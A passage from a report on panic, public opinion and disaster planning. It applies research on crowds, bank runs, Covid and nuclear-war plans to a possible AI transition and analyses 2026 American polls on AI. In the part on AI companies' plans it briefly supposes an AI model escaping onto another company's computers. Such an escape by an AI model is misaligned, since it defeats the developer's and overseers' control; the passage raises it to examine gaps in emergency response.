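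The finding also depends on the definition of panic, which researchers still dispute, according to *Can We Agree on Panic?* (Aguirre, 2025). If the word means great fear, panic is common. Some engineers who use a broad definition find it in every major crowd disaster. Researchers who require flight, disregard for others and self-defeating behaviour, all three together, will find few cases almost regardless of what happens. Calling panic rare is also a judgement, not a measured rate, because nobody has counted all the emergencies in which people could have panicked.

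I think the strict definition is still the useful one here. When officials hide a danger, it is usually because they expect people to trample one another or riot. Evidence that people rarely trample one another counts against that decision, and fear alone wouldn't justify it.

### The "War of the Worlds" broadcast

The most famous example of mass panic followed the American network CBS's broadcast of Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds* on 30 October 1938. In the play, realistic news bulletins report a Martian invasion of New Jersey. The next morning, newspapers described nationwide terror. The Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril gave the story academic support in his book *The Invasion from Mars* (1940).

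Cantril estimated that 6 million people had heard the play. In a national poll, 28 per cent of listeners said they had taken it for news, and 70 per cent of those said it had frightened or disturbed them. The number of frightened people would then be

6,000,000 × 0.28 × 0.70 ≈ 1,200,000.

The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow dispute this estimate in Slate (2013). The pollsters interviewed people six weeks after the broadcast, when sensational newspaper stories could have influenced their memories. Cantril admitted that the poll's audience figure was more than twice as high as any other. On the night of the play, a ratings company had telephoned 5,000 households, and only 2 per cent were listening to Welles. Cantril preferred the poll because it included small communities and homes without telephones.

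A worse mistake was to treat frightened listeners as panicking ones. People often enjoyed being frightened by a radio drama and stayed in their chairs. But Time's *Radio* column, reviewing Cantril's book, reported that 1,200,000 listeners "ran for the exits", looked out for Martians or otherwise behaved oddly.

Hardly anyone seems to have fled because of the broadcast. The historian A. Brad Schwartz read 1,974 surviving letters about it. Six of the writers had fled their homes and at least thirteen more had been ready to, according to Reason's *Fake News and False Memories*. Letter writers aren't a random sample of listeners, but other evidence points the same way. Cantril's own researchers asked six New York hospitals, and none had a record of anyone who came in because of the play. *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* (Pooley and Socolow, 2018) says that on a generous reading fewer than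 50 people, in a country of about 130 million, were frightened enough to flee outside.

The correction can also understate how many people were frightened. Pooley and Socolow write in Slate that the play fooled "almost nobody", but an audience of 2 per cent of 130 million people is still 2.6 million. If Cantril's percentages applied to that smaller audience, about half a million listeners would have been frightened. His percentages are probably too high, so the number may be much lower. Schwartz told Michigan Public in 2015 that "the hysteria existed but it was smaller than people tend to think".

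Cantril's book was also more careful than its reputation suggests. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) shows that the book's main argument was about listeners who "checked up" on the broadcast by comparing it with other evidence. Herta Herzog, a researcher, had noticed how much this checking mattered when she interviewed frightened listeners. People check real disaster warnings in much the same way.

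Something similar happened in Sweden in 1973, when a radio station broadcast a fictional news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. Quarantelli describes a systematic survey afterwards that found fewer than 10 per cent of the audience had believed the programme, fewer than 1 per cent had done anything about it, and nobody had fled. A planner who reads that the public is panicking should therefore ask what people have actually done.

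### How a run works

Johnson's third case, after the fire and the concert, was a run on the Home State Savings Bank in Cincinnati in 1985. In a bank run, customers rush to take out their savings and may ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that this can happen even if every customer acts sensibly.

Suppose ten people have each put 100 into a bank. The bank keeps 200 in cash and has lent the other 800 to local businesses, which will repay 900 in a year. If everyone waits, the bank will have 1,100 and can pay each customer 110. But if it needs money today, it has to sell the loans at half price.

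The first two customers who withdraw get their money from the cash. To pay the third, the bank has to sell loans of 200 to raise 100, which leaves less for everyone who waits. What one customer should do therefore depends on what she expects the other nine to do:

| Others who withdraw today | What she gets if she waits | What she gets if she withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 110 | 100 |
| 3 | 96 | 100 |
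| 4 | 75 | 100 |
| 5 | 45 | 100 |
| 9 | 0 | 60 on average |

She should wait if she expects no more than two others to withdraw, and otherwise withdraw too. If all ten withdraw, the bank can raise only 600, so the first six customers get 100 each and the last four get nothing. Even the first six each get 10 less than they would have if everyone had waited.

Each of these customers is acting in her own interest, given what she expects the others to do. So a bank run needn't be panic, even though people in the queue may be frightened.

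This also means that reassurance may not work. Suppose the manager announces that the loans are sound, and the customer believes him. She should still withdraw her money if she thinks three others won't believe him. His announcement might even make her more worried about them, because managers don't usually announce such things when customers are calm.

If the government instead promises that every customer will get 110 whatever happens to the bank, waiting is the better choice in every row of the table. Once people believe the promise, they have no reason to run, and the government may never have to pay. But a bank whose customers no longer worry can lend more recklessly, so governments that insure deposits also have to supervise banks.

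People also have to believe that whoever makes the promise can pay. Home State belonged to a private insurance fund in Ohio, but its losses were larger than the fund. Customers of other banks insured by the fund then began withdrawing their savings too. The governor closed about 70 of these banks, and most reopened only after they had obtained federal insurance or another bank had taken them over. When customers queued outside the British bank Northern Rock in 2007, officials said it was solvent. But British deposit insurance then covered only the first £2,000 in full, and the queues continued until the government promised to guarantee people's savings.

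### Shortages and share prices

The shortages of toilet paper and pasta in 2020 worked in much the same way. Suppose a shop has 120 packs for 100 households that normally buy one each a week. If 21 households buy a second pack, somebody goes without. Shoppers who see the gap on the shelf have a good reason to buy extra next time. In Britain, the market research firm Kantar reported that only about 3 per cent of people who bought dried pasta took extraordinary amounts. Most shoppers had added a few items and gone to the shops more often. People stuck at home also needed to buy more toilet paper because they were no longer using the supply at work.

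A minister who asks people not to hoard implies that others are hoarding. Shops can do more to prevent it by limiting each customer to two packs and refilling the shelves in view of customers. The limit leaves more for later customers, so they have less reason to hurry.

Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. Clarke describes how officials spread the idea that the public might panic. Meanwhile, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, prepared about $50 billion in extra banknotes. The extra notes would have helped if many people had wanted cash, but talk of panic gave people a reason to withdraw money early.

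Investors who sell shares after reading an alarming scenario about AI may simply have decided that some companies are worth less. Their selling resembles a run only if they sell because they expect others to sell first. A fall in prices doesn't show which motive they had, and neither is irrational in itself.

### Leaving when nobody told you to

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. The advice covered about 3,400 people, but a later survey for the government estimated that 144,000 people living within 15 miles had left.

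They responded far more strongly than the governor had asked, but most of them don't seem to have panicked. Families packed their cars and drove to relatives or hotels. The plant's owners and several government bodies had given conflicting accounts of the danger, and federal experts worried for days that a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor might explode. Little radiation had escaped, but the families couldn't have known that, and for many of them a few days away was a small inconvenience compared with a possible disaster.

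Sensible decisions like these can still cause trouble. If people who live 15 miles away fill the roads, those next to the plant may not get out in time. Planners will underestimate the traffic if they assume that only the people they warned will leave. They can plan for extra cars and explain why the boundary is where it is, but people who distrust the explanation will probably ignore the boundary.

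### Elite panic

In *Elites and Panic* (2008), the sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess use the term "elite panic" to discuss how people in power may fear public panic, cause a panic, or panic themselves. Their examples include the American anthrax attacks of 2001, in which someone mailed letters containing deadly bacteria.

Officials who expect the public to panic may withhold information and play down a danger. People then hear something more alarming from a neighbour or a foreign newspaper, and conclude that the officials are hiding the truth. They stop trusting official advice, and some take drastic precautions of their own. The officials see this as proof that the public can't cope with bad news, and tell them even less next time.

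Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the mayor of New York urged people to go about their lives, and later said he had wanted to avoid panic. President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in March 2020 that he was playing the virus down to avoid creating a panic. People who believed such reassurances had less reason to try to avoid infection.

Fear of the public can also lead officials to use force against people who need help. In *7/7 and the promise of community resilience*, Drury and Cocking mention Rebecca Solnit's accounts of the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005. In San Francisco, the mayor authorised soldiers and police to kill looters. In New Orleans, the mayor moved police from rescue work to stopping looters while people were still waiting on rooftops. Many reports of violence in New Orleans later turned out to be false or exaggerated.

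Clarke and Chess themselves call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and one weakness of the concept is that it can rest on a double standard. Researchers who insist that a frightened crowd isn't panicking unless it behaves selfishly and foolishly should apply the same test to a frightened mayor. A mayor who sends police after looters may be badly mistaken, but that doesn't mean he has lost control of himself.

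Motives are hard to establish, too. "I didn't want to cause a panic" is a convenient excuse for a politician who wanted to protect the economy or his own reputation. Officials may also say little because they don't know much. The examples are mostly famous failures, so they can't show how often officials behave like this. Schneier's *Elite Panic* quotes an interview in which Solnit gives a more sweeping version, attributing a dark view of human nature to elites in general. That is hard to reconcile with the many officials who have given frank warnings.

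Bank runs are another objection, because an official's fear of panic can be justified there. If a regulator announces on Monday that a bank is weak and promises a guarantee on Friday, her announcement may cause the bank to fail in between, so she has good reason to keep quiet until the guarantee is ready. But this justifies a delay of only hours or days, and only where people can gain by acting before others. It's a poor reason to hide the dangers of a virus, since people who learn about it early and stay at home make their neighbours safer.

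The same test can help a government that learns of a dangerous AI model. If publishing the finding would show thieves how to steal the model, or set off a rush to withdraw money, officials may need time to put protections in place first. If they expect only fear and anger, they should publish it.

### From a burning building to a changing world

Nearly all this research concerns visible dangers that struck one place and ended quickly. An AI transition could last for years and affect every country, and many people would learn about it from their phones. Applying the research to such a transition means extrapolating, as the military sponsors of the 1950s did when they paid for studies of peacetime disasters to learn about nuclear war. Their extrapolation has not been tested, because no nuclear war has followed.

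The finding that fear seldom turns into panic probably carries over best to an AI transition, since it holds for dangers as different as fires and air raids. Polls that show widespread fear of AI are therefore not evidence that people are about to panic. Mass flight also seems unlikely, because people need somewhere to flee to. But people could compete for things they expect to run out, such as cash, medicines or places in a country that seems safer, and planners should worry more about these runs than about stampedes.

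The evidence for solidarity is less reassuring. Passengers in a smoky tunnel can see that they are all in the same danger. Someone who loses her job to AI may be at home while her neighbour's shares in an AI company go up. The two may not think of themselves as a group, or they may join opposing ones. Drury and Reicher's suggestion that panic describes lone individuals better than crowds is therefore a reason for concern, although nobody has tested it on a danger that people face mostly through screens.

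Help also tends to come from outside the affected area, and in a global crisis there may be no unaffected area to send it. When a river floods one town, lorries can bring food from the next, but not if every town is short of food. The psychologists Krzysztof Kaniasty and Fran Norris found that the support people receive after a disaster often declines while they still need it. People in the bombed cities of the Second World War carried on for months, but under governments with unusual powers and against an enemy most of them recognised.

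Planners can prepare for runs without knowing whether people would be generous or selfish. Suppose criminals use AI to shut down card payments across a country for three days. A government that has stored extra banknotes and agreed purchase limits with supermarkets can announce both measures when it tells people about the shutdown. If it has prepared only an appeal for calm, sensible people will go straight to the shops.

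## What the public thinks and does about AI

In polls from 2025 and 2026, the public appears neither apathetic nor panicked about AI. Most Americans say they are worried about AI and want companies to develop it more slowly. But hardly any treated it as their main issue in the congressional elections of November 2026, and their clearest action so far has been to oppose data centres near their homes. Opinion in other countries varies widely.

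### What Americans say

Five national polls of American adults appeared within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026. Public First interviewed 2,064 people online for the news site Politico on 13–15 September, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). YouGov interviewed 2,051 people on 16–18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Reuters and Ipsos questioned 1,277 people online over the four days to 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling institute, interviewed 2,140 people on 24–28 September. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes the results. Quinnipiac University Poll published the fifth, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September.

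| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | What should happen to AI development | Slowing it down was the popular answer, and very few wanted to stop it completely |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether slowing AI down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or silent |
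| AP-NORC | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |

People worry more about humans using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm on its own, and more about hacking and job losses than about extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about harm by humans using AI, and 33 per cent about harm by AI agents acting alone. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would break into secure computers, 65 per cent a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33 per cent a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

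Many people are both hopeful and fearful about AI. Most respondents to the CBS News poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and most expected medical and scientific breakthroughs. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose between safe development and staying in the lead, 73 per cent chose safe development and 23 per cent chose the lead. The two polls are compatible, because a person can want the United States to lead and still care more about safety.

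### How much depends on the question

The share of Americans who fear for human survival depends on which answers one counts. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's statement that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", a figure that includes everyone who saw a moderate risk. Both figures seem to conflict with ABC's 33 per cent.

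The polls agree much more closely on the stronger answers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38 per cent were very concerned, and in the Politico poll, 37 per cent saw a significant risk or near certainty. So roughly a third of Americans seem to have a strong fear of extinction. About another third have a milder fear, and some of them may not have thought about extinction until a pollster raised it.

Support for stopping AI varies for a similar reason. Hardly anyone in the CBS News poll wanted to stop AI completely. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing and continuing, so those who preferred a slower pace had to pick one or say they didn't know. In that poll, 48 per cent chose a pause and 31 per cent chose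 to continue. A politician could cite these polls to claim either that almost nobody wants to halt AI or that nearly half the country does.

Some poll questions are worded so that one answer is hard to refuse. In a 2025 poll described in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77 per cent said companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23 per cent said they should move fast and risk mistakes. Few people would choose to rush and risk mistakes with any technology. When a Reuters/Ipsos poll let people say they weren't sure, about a third gave no opinion on whether a slowdown would be good.

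Some respondents will also agree with almost any statement, because agreeing is polite or takes less thought. Suppose that 10 per cent do this, and that 60 per cent of the others really want AI slowed down. A pollster who asks people whether they agree that AI should slow down will then report 64 per cent support (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60). She can detect the problem by giving half her sample the opposite statement. If everyone else agrees with exactly one of the two, then

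share agreeing with the statement + share agreeing with its opposite = 1 + *a*,

where *a* is the share who agree with anything. In this example the shares are 64 and 46 per cent, which add up to 110.

A late 2025 poll for the campaign group Demand Progress is open to this objection. It found that 81 per cent of Democrats and 74 per cent of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. Quinnipiac's finding that 86 per cent support independent safety standards, even if they slow development, may also be somewhat inflated. AP-NORC's question about pace is more trustworthy because "too fast", "too slow" and "about right" are all easy answers to give.

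### Whether worry is growing

All the September polls followed a summer of alarming news about AI, and the earliest began a day after the head of Anthropic called for a slower pace. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown. The polls might therefore reflect a brief fright.

The best way to check whether opinion has changed is to ask the same question repeatedly. In April 2025, 44 per cent of the 1,562 adults in a Quinnipiac survey thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 38 per cent thought the opposite (Barron, 2025, *Quinnipiac Poll*). By March 2026 the first figure had risen to 55 per cent of 1,397 adults (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). In September it was 53 per cent. The increase came before the events of the summer, and opinion on this question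 was about the same after them. The question concerns daily life, so those events may still have raised fear of extinction without changing the answers.

Part of the increase may reflect a generally darker mood. In AP-NORC's regular polling (2026), the share of respondents saying the country is heading in the wrong direction rose from 62 per cent in April 2025 to 72 per cent a year later, and was 73 per cent in September 2026. Quinnipiac's figures followed nearly the same path, and a person who thinks everything is getting worse will probably think so about AI as well.

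The longer-term rise in concern about AI is harder to explain by general pessimism about the country. Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025) cites a question that the Pew Research Center has repeated since 2021. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025, with most of the rise between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Yet the share who said the country was heading in the wrong direction fell slightly, from 67 per cent in October 2021 to 62 per cent in June 2025.

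Public support for slowing AI down dates back to at least 2023. In a YouGov poll that July, 72 per cent of 1,001 American voters preferred to slow AI's development and 8 per cent preferred to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The think tank that commissioned the poll favours caution about AI, so the exact figure should be treated with care, but later polls by news organisations point in the same direction.

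### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a spring 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 34 per cent of people were more concerned than excited about it. The share was about 50 per cent in the United States and Italy but only 16 per cent in South Korea, where most people said they were equally concerned and excited.

An older survey suggests that trust in government differs even more. In the 2023 survey of 17 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, reported by Axios, 71 per cent of people thought AI needed regulation. Confidence that the government could regulate it ranged from 86 per cent in China and 70 per cent in India to 49 per cent in the United States and 45 per cent in Britain. People in China may be wary of criticising their government to a pollster, and attitudes may have changed as AI has become much more capable. Even so, a planner shouldn't assume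 that American opinion in September 2026 is a guide to what people in Seoul or Delhi think.

### AI as an election issue

People can worry about AI and still care more about the price of food. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that, before the elections, 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84 per cent for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues. The percentages for all 16 add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. AI was slightly below the average of 51 per cent per issue.

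The figure is much lower when questions make people choose. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that in an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena, fewer than 1 per cent named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. When Pew let voters say in their own words what they most wanted candidates to discuss, 29 per cent mentioned the economy and 9 per cent mentioned ethics in government, the next most common subject, according to *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai* in the Lithuanian newspaper *Kauno diena*. No more than 9 per cent can therefore have mentioned AI.

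AI and data centres also ranked low in Gallup's poll, tenth of eleven issues and ahead only of climate change. Half of the 1,057 registered voters Gallup telephoned on 1–19 October called the economy extremely important, as UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports. But Emerson College's September poll, which Kauno diena also cites, found that AI regulation was among the leading influences on voters' decisions, along with the war in Iran, jobs and petrol prices.

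In exit polls, AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The Cato Institute gives similar figures for particular states, such as 55 per cent in Ohio and 57 per cent in Texas. These figures are consistent with the low rankings because a voter can have several major factors. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

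It is also hard to tell whether AI changed anyone's vote. Climate Power, an environmental campaign group, commissioned an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in close contests (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). People who already supported the Democrats would probably have preferred them on this issue too. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

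The gap between belief and priority is widest among people who fear AI most. In September, 17 per cent of adults in the Politico poll said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Even if everyone who voted mainly on AI came from this group, roughly 16 in every 17 people in it would have voted mainly on something else. Some may have clicked the most dramatic answer without thinking. Others may expect the disaster to come long after the next Congress, or have seen no candidate who would prevent it.

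### What people have done

Opposition to data centres is the best-documented public action against AI. In November 2026, voters in many places considered local measures to restrict them and approved the great majority, according to the Cato Institute, which is critical of such bans. Some measures banned new data centres outright or for a time, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. The successful measures were concentrated in Ohio, which had 21 of them.

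Many of these voters were probably thinking about more immediate problems than superintelligence. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. People have objected to airports and rubbish dumps on similar grounds. But worry about AI also seems to play some part. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were less willing to accept a data centre than those who expected it to help society.

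Blocking a data centre may also do little to slow AI, because the company can build it somewhere else. The Cato Institute points to Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia as an example of where the investment might go. A town that votes no can reliably protect itself from the noise, but the company may still train the same AI model at another site.

Street protest looks much smaller on the available evidence. A photograph in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) shows what its caption calls "a small group" with signs outside New York's City Hall on 5 October, before a hearing on AI safety. Measuring the size of the movement would require counts from many cities over many months, not one photograph.

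American voters are using AI more and worrying about it more. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, 63 per cent were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. The share who used it at least monthly rose 6 points over the second half of 2025, to 48 per cent. Voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use it at least monthly, and the younger group's worry had risen more than average.

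People can worry about AI and keep using it without being hypocrites. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent thought AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent thought it was good for them personally. A student who gives up her chatbot loses a useful tool and doesn't noticeably slow the industry, so continued use is poor evidence that people aren't worried.

Opinion polls can't replace counts of other kinds of action. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 70 per cent of Americans said AI would reduce job opportunities, but that figure doesn't show whether any of them saved more money or retrained for other work. To find out how many people write to their legislators about AI, someone has to count the letters and separate them from form letters sent by campaign groups. University enrolment, household savings and job applications could show whether people are preparing for a different economy, but their causes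 are hard to separate. If fewer students choose computer science, for example, they may expect AI to do the work, or they may have heard that technology companies are hiring fewer graduates.

### Whether people lack something to do

One explanation for this is that many people are worried about AI but see nothing useful they can do about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times). He is only one man, but polls suggest that many people would find it hard to say who might act for them. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

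People also doubt that anyone could control the most powerful systems. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

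These questions measure trust in leaders and expectations about machines, not efficacy in Witte's sense. Americans seem fairly confident that some actions would work, since 91 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Their doubts are more about whether the people in charge will act. A voter who thinks safety standards would help, but that neither party will introduce them, may do as little as one who thinks the standards are useless.

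The data-centre votes fit this explanation well, because a ballot measure gives people an easy and definite way to stop a particular building, and many used it. The votes are also evidence against the broader claim that the public feels helpless about everything to do with AI. But they fit equally well with the explanation that people act on noise and electricity bills because they care about those things, and fear superintelligence too little to do much about it. A third possibility is that people do fear superintelligence but find a war and the cost of healthcare more urgent.

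The polls show no sign of panic, such as fleeing or hoarding. They show people who want AI to develop more slowly but keep using it and vote on the economy. Polls are poor at detecting panic, though, because they record what people tell an interviewer on an ordinary day. Bank withdrawals and shop sales in the days after a frightening AI incident would be better evidence.

Researchers could test the explanations for inaction with an experiment. They could give a large sample of people the same account of the dangers and an easy way to write to a legislator about a particular AI safety bill. A randomly chosen half would also read truthful evidence that such letters had changed votes in the past. If that half sent many more letters, doubt that acting makes a difference would be part of the reason people do so little. If hardly anyone in either half wrote, weak concern or more urgent problems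 would become likelier explanations.

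## How governments and companies respond

Individuals can do little about AI on their own, so much depends on how governments and companies prepare. Their record with other rare disasters is mixed. They have written plans that nobody could have carried out, prepared for one version of a danger and then faced another, and left dangers off their lists of risks because nobody could estimate them. But they spent years in the 1990s fixing the Y2K bug before it could do much harm, and afterwards many people decided there had never been a danger.

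### Plans that could not have worked

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled oil along the coast of Alaska. The sociologist Lee Clarke, who later wrote about elite panic, went there to study the response. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, he recalls finding that Valdez, a small town at the end of the Alaskan pipeline, had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

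The oil companies had plans for spills. One accounted for 4,000 barrels of oil. Weather would remove 400, skimmers would collect 1,000, another 1,000 would disperse, and crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore, leaving only 2.5 per cent of the oil. But according to Clarke, nobody had ever recovered even 20 per cent of a spill on open water. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can succeed, and applied them almost unchanged to huge ones.

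Clarke's 1999 book *Mission Improbable* describes "fantasy documents", which are plans that have no chance of working but reassure people that somebody is in control. Its examples include American plans for nuclear war.

From 1978 the American government relied mainly on evacuating cities during the crisis it expected before a Soviet attack. *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes the scheme. About 145 million people, two-thirds of the population, lived in some 400 high-risk areas. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assumed they would have three to seven days to leave, because Soviet leaders would need about a week to evacuate their own cities first. It believed evacuation could raise the share of Americans who initially survived from about 40 per cent to as much as 80 per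 cent.

The Texas Observer (1980) reported that Houston scoffed at the idea of moving nearly two million people in three days. The roads alone don't rule it out. Two million people in 72 hours is about 28,000 an hour, or 9,300 cars with three people in each. Assuming a motorway lane carries 2,000 cars an hour, five lanes would be enough if they stayed full day and night and no cars broke down.

In 2005, as Hurricane Rita approached, more than two million people left the Houston area. Cars ran out of petrol in enormous traffic jams, and around a hundred people died during the evacuation. But those who got out reached towns with electricity, shops and hospitals, and most could soon go home. After a nuclear war, evacuees might have to live for months in places that were short of food.

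FEMA had barely begun to plan for that stage. By late 1983 its planners had finished 1,489 of the 3,135 initial plans for moving and receiving people, concentrating on areas near military bases instead of the big cities. They had finished none of the "enhanced" plans for keeping police, food factories and other essential services going. Of the 3,063 emergency operating centres, 2,713 failed to meet FEMA's standards.

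GAO did not examine the assumptions behind the evacuation scheme, such as that there would be days of warning. An auditor who only counts finished plans can report steady progress on a scheme that will never work. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, thought evacuation could save many lives, but only under certain conditions. According to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, people would need time to find or build shelters, and the enemy would have to attack the places they had left rather than where they had gone.

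In a review of Clarke's book, Guillén (2001) explains that fantasy documents usually come out of conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, protesters and local governments, rather than from officials trying to deceive the public. A regulator demands a plan, a company has to produce one, and nobody involved gains much by admitting that the task may be impossible. Guillén also criticises Clarke for not settling whether these plans merely do nothing or cause harm. He suspects they cause harm, because people who believe they have a good plan become less watchful and put less effort into prevention.

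Clarke thinks some planning is useful, and he describes disasters in which realistic plans helped. Readers can check for warning signs of a fantasy document by asking whether anyone has rehearsed the plan, whether its figures come from much smaller emergencies, and what happens after the first step.

AI companies' plans look weakest on what to do if prevention fails. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that their policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how companies, cloud providers and governments would respond together. For example, if an AI model escaped onto another company's computers, its developer might know which test the model had failed but still not know whom to contact.

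### The wrong pandemic

British officials had planned for a pandemic for years before Covid-19, but they had planned for influenza. In 2019 many people believed that Britain was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called this belief "dangerously mistaken" in the *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024).

Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, traces much of the failure to the scenarios that officials used. Their risk assessment had one worst case for influenza and another for new infectious diseases. The 2019 versions were:

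| | Pandemic influenza | New infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Other casualties | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Effect of countermeasures | Left out of the estimate | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

Officials based the scenario for new diseases on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. The experts who advised them had called such an outbreak likely, but warned that they couldn't estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. The warning had little effect on planning, and 200 deaths became the worst case for any new disease other than influenza.

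As a result, officials had no reason to build a large system for testing and contact tracing. In the influenza scenario, they treated mass illness as inevitable and planned to cope with the consequences. In the other scenario, they planned to trace contacts, but only for an outbreak of about 2,000 cases. Covid-19 required tracing on the scale of the influenza scenario, and Britain had no system it could expand quickly enough.

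The small scenario left out much of the risk. If officials had given a new disease as deadly as the influenza scenario a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, their estimate would have implied an average of 820 deaths a year. That is about four times as many as the 200-death outbreak would have caused if it had happened every year.

Some of the preparations may not have existed. Between 2008 and 2019, the risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked the government for it but received only interim plans that health agencies had written for their own use, and Hallett isn't satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

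Government departments and several witnesses to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry called the pandemic a "black swan", meaning a catastrophe that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Heather Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, rejects this because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that new coronaviruses could infect and kill people. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had also warned the prime minister in a 2013 letter that officials weren't consistently using the government's risk assessment to prevent disasters. He repeated the warning twice in 2014.

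Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessment, replied that nobody can plan for everything and that her staff couldn't have handled several pandemic scenarios. Her point about staffing is fair, but preparing a few scenarios that differed in how a disease spreads would have cost almost nothing compared with the pandemic. British output fell by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of a lockdown whose side effects nobody had assessed in advance.

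Preparing for influenza was sensible, and Hallett still considers it the greatest pandemic risk. The mistake was to assume that other pandemics would be like it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planning for more demanding scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. Britain is a partial exception. Its influenza scenario involved far more deaths than Covid-19 caused there, but preparing for it didn't provide the tools that Covid-19 required. A government could make the same mistake with AI by preparing thoroughly for criminals who misuse a model and hardly at all for a model that causes harm without being told to.

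### What a risk register leaves out

The British government's risk list included coronaviruses but misjudged how large an outbreak could be. Other dangers never get onto the list because the assessment has a two-year horizon and a minimum likelihood, as an earlier section described. Hallett's report gives the exact rules and shows how they changed.

In 2014 and 2016, officials left out any emergency with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year if the chance is spread evenly. In 2019, they left out anything with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance over the next one to two years, or between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 a year. So the minimum annual likelihood hardly changed, but the period that officials considered shrank from five years to two at most. Until 2019, officials also assessed national security risks separately over 20 years,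 but they then merged that assessment with the shorter-term one.

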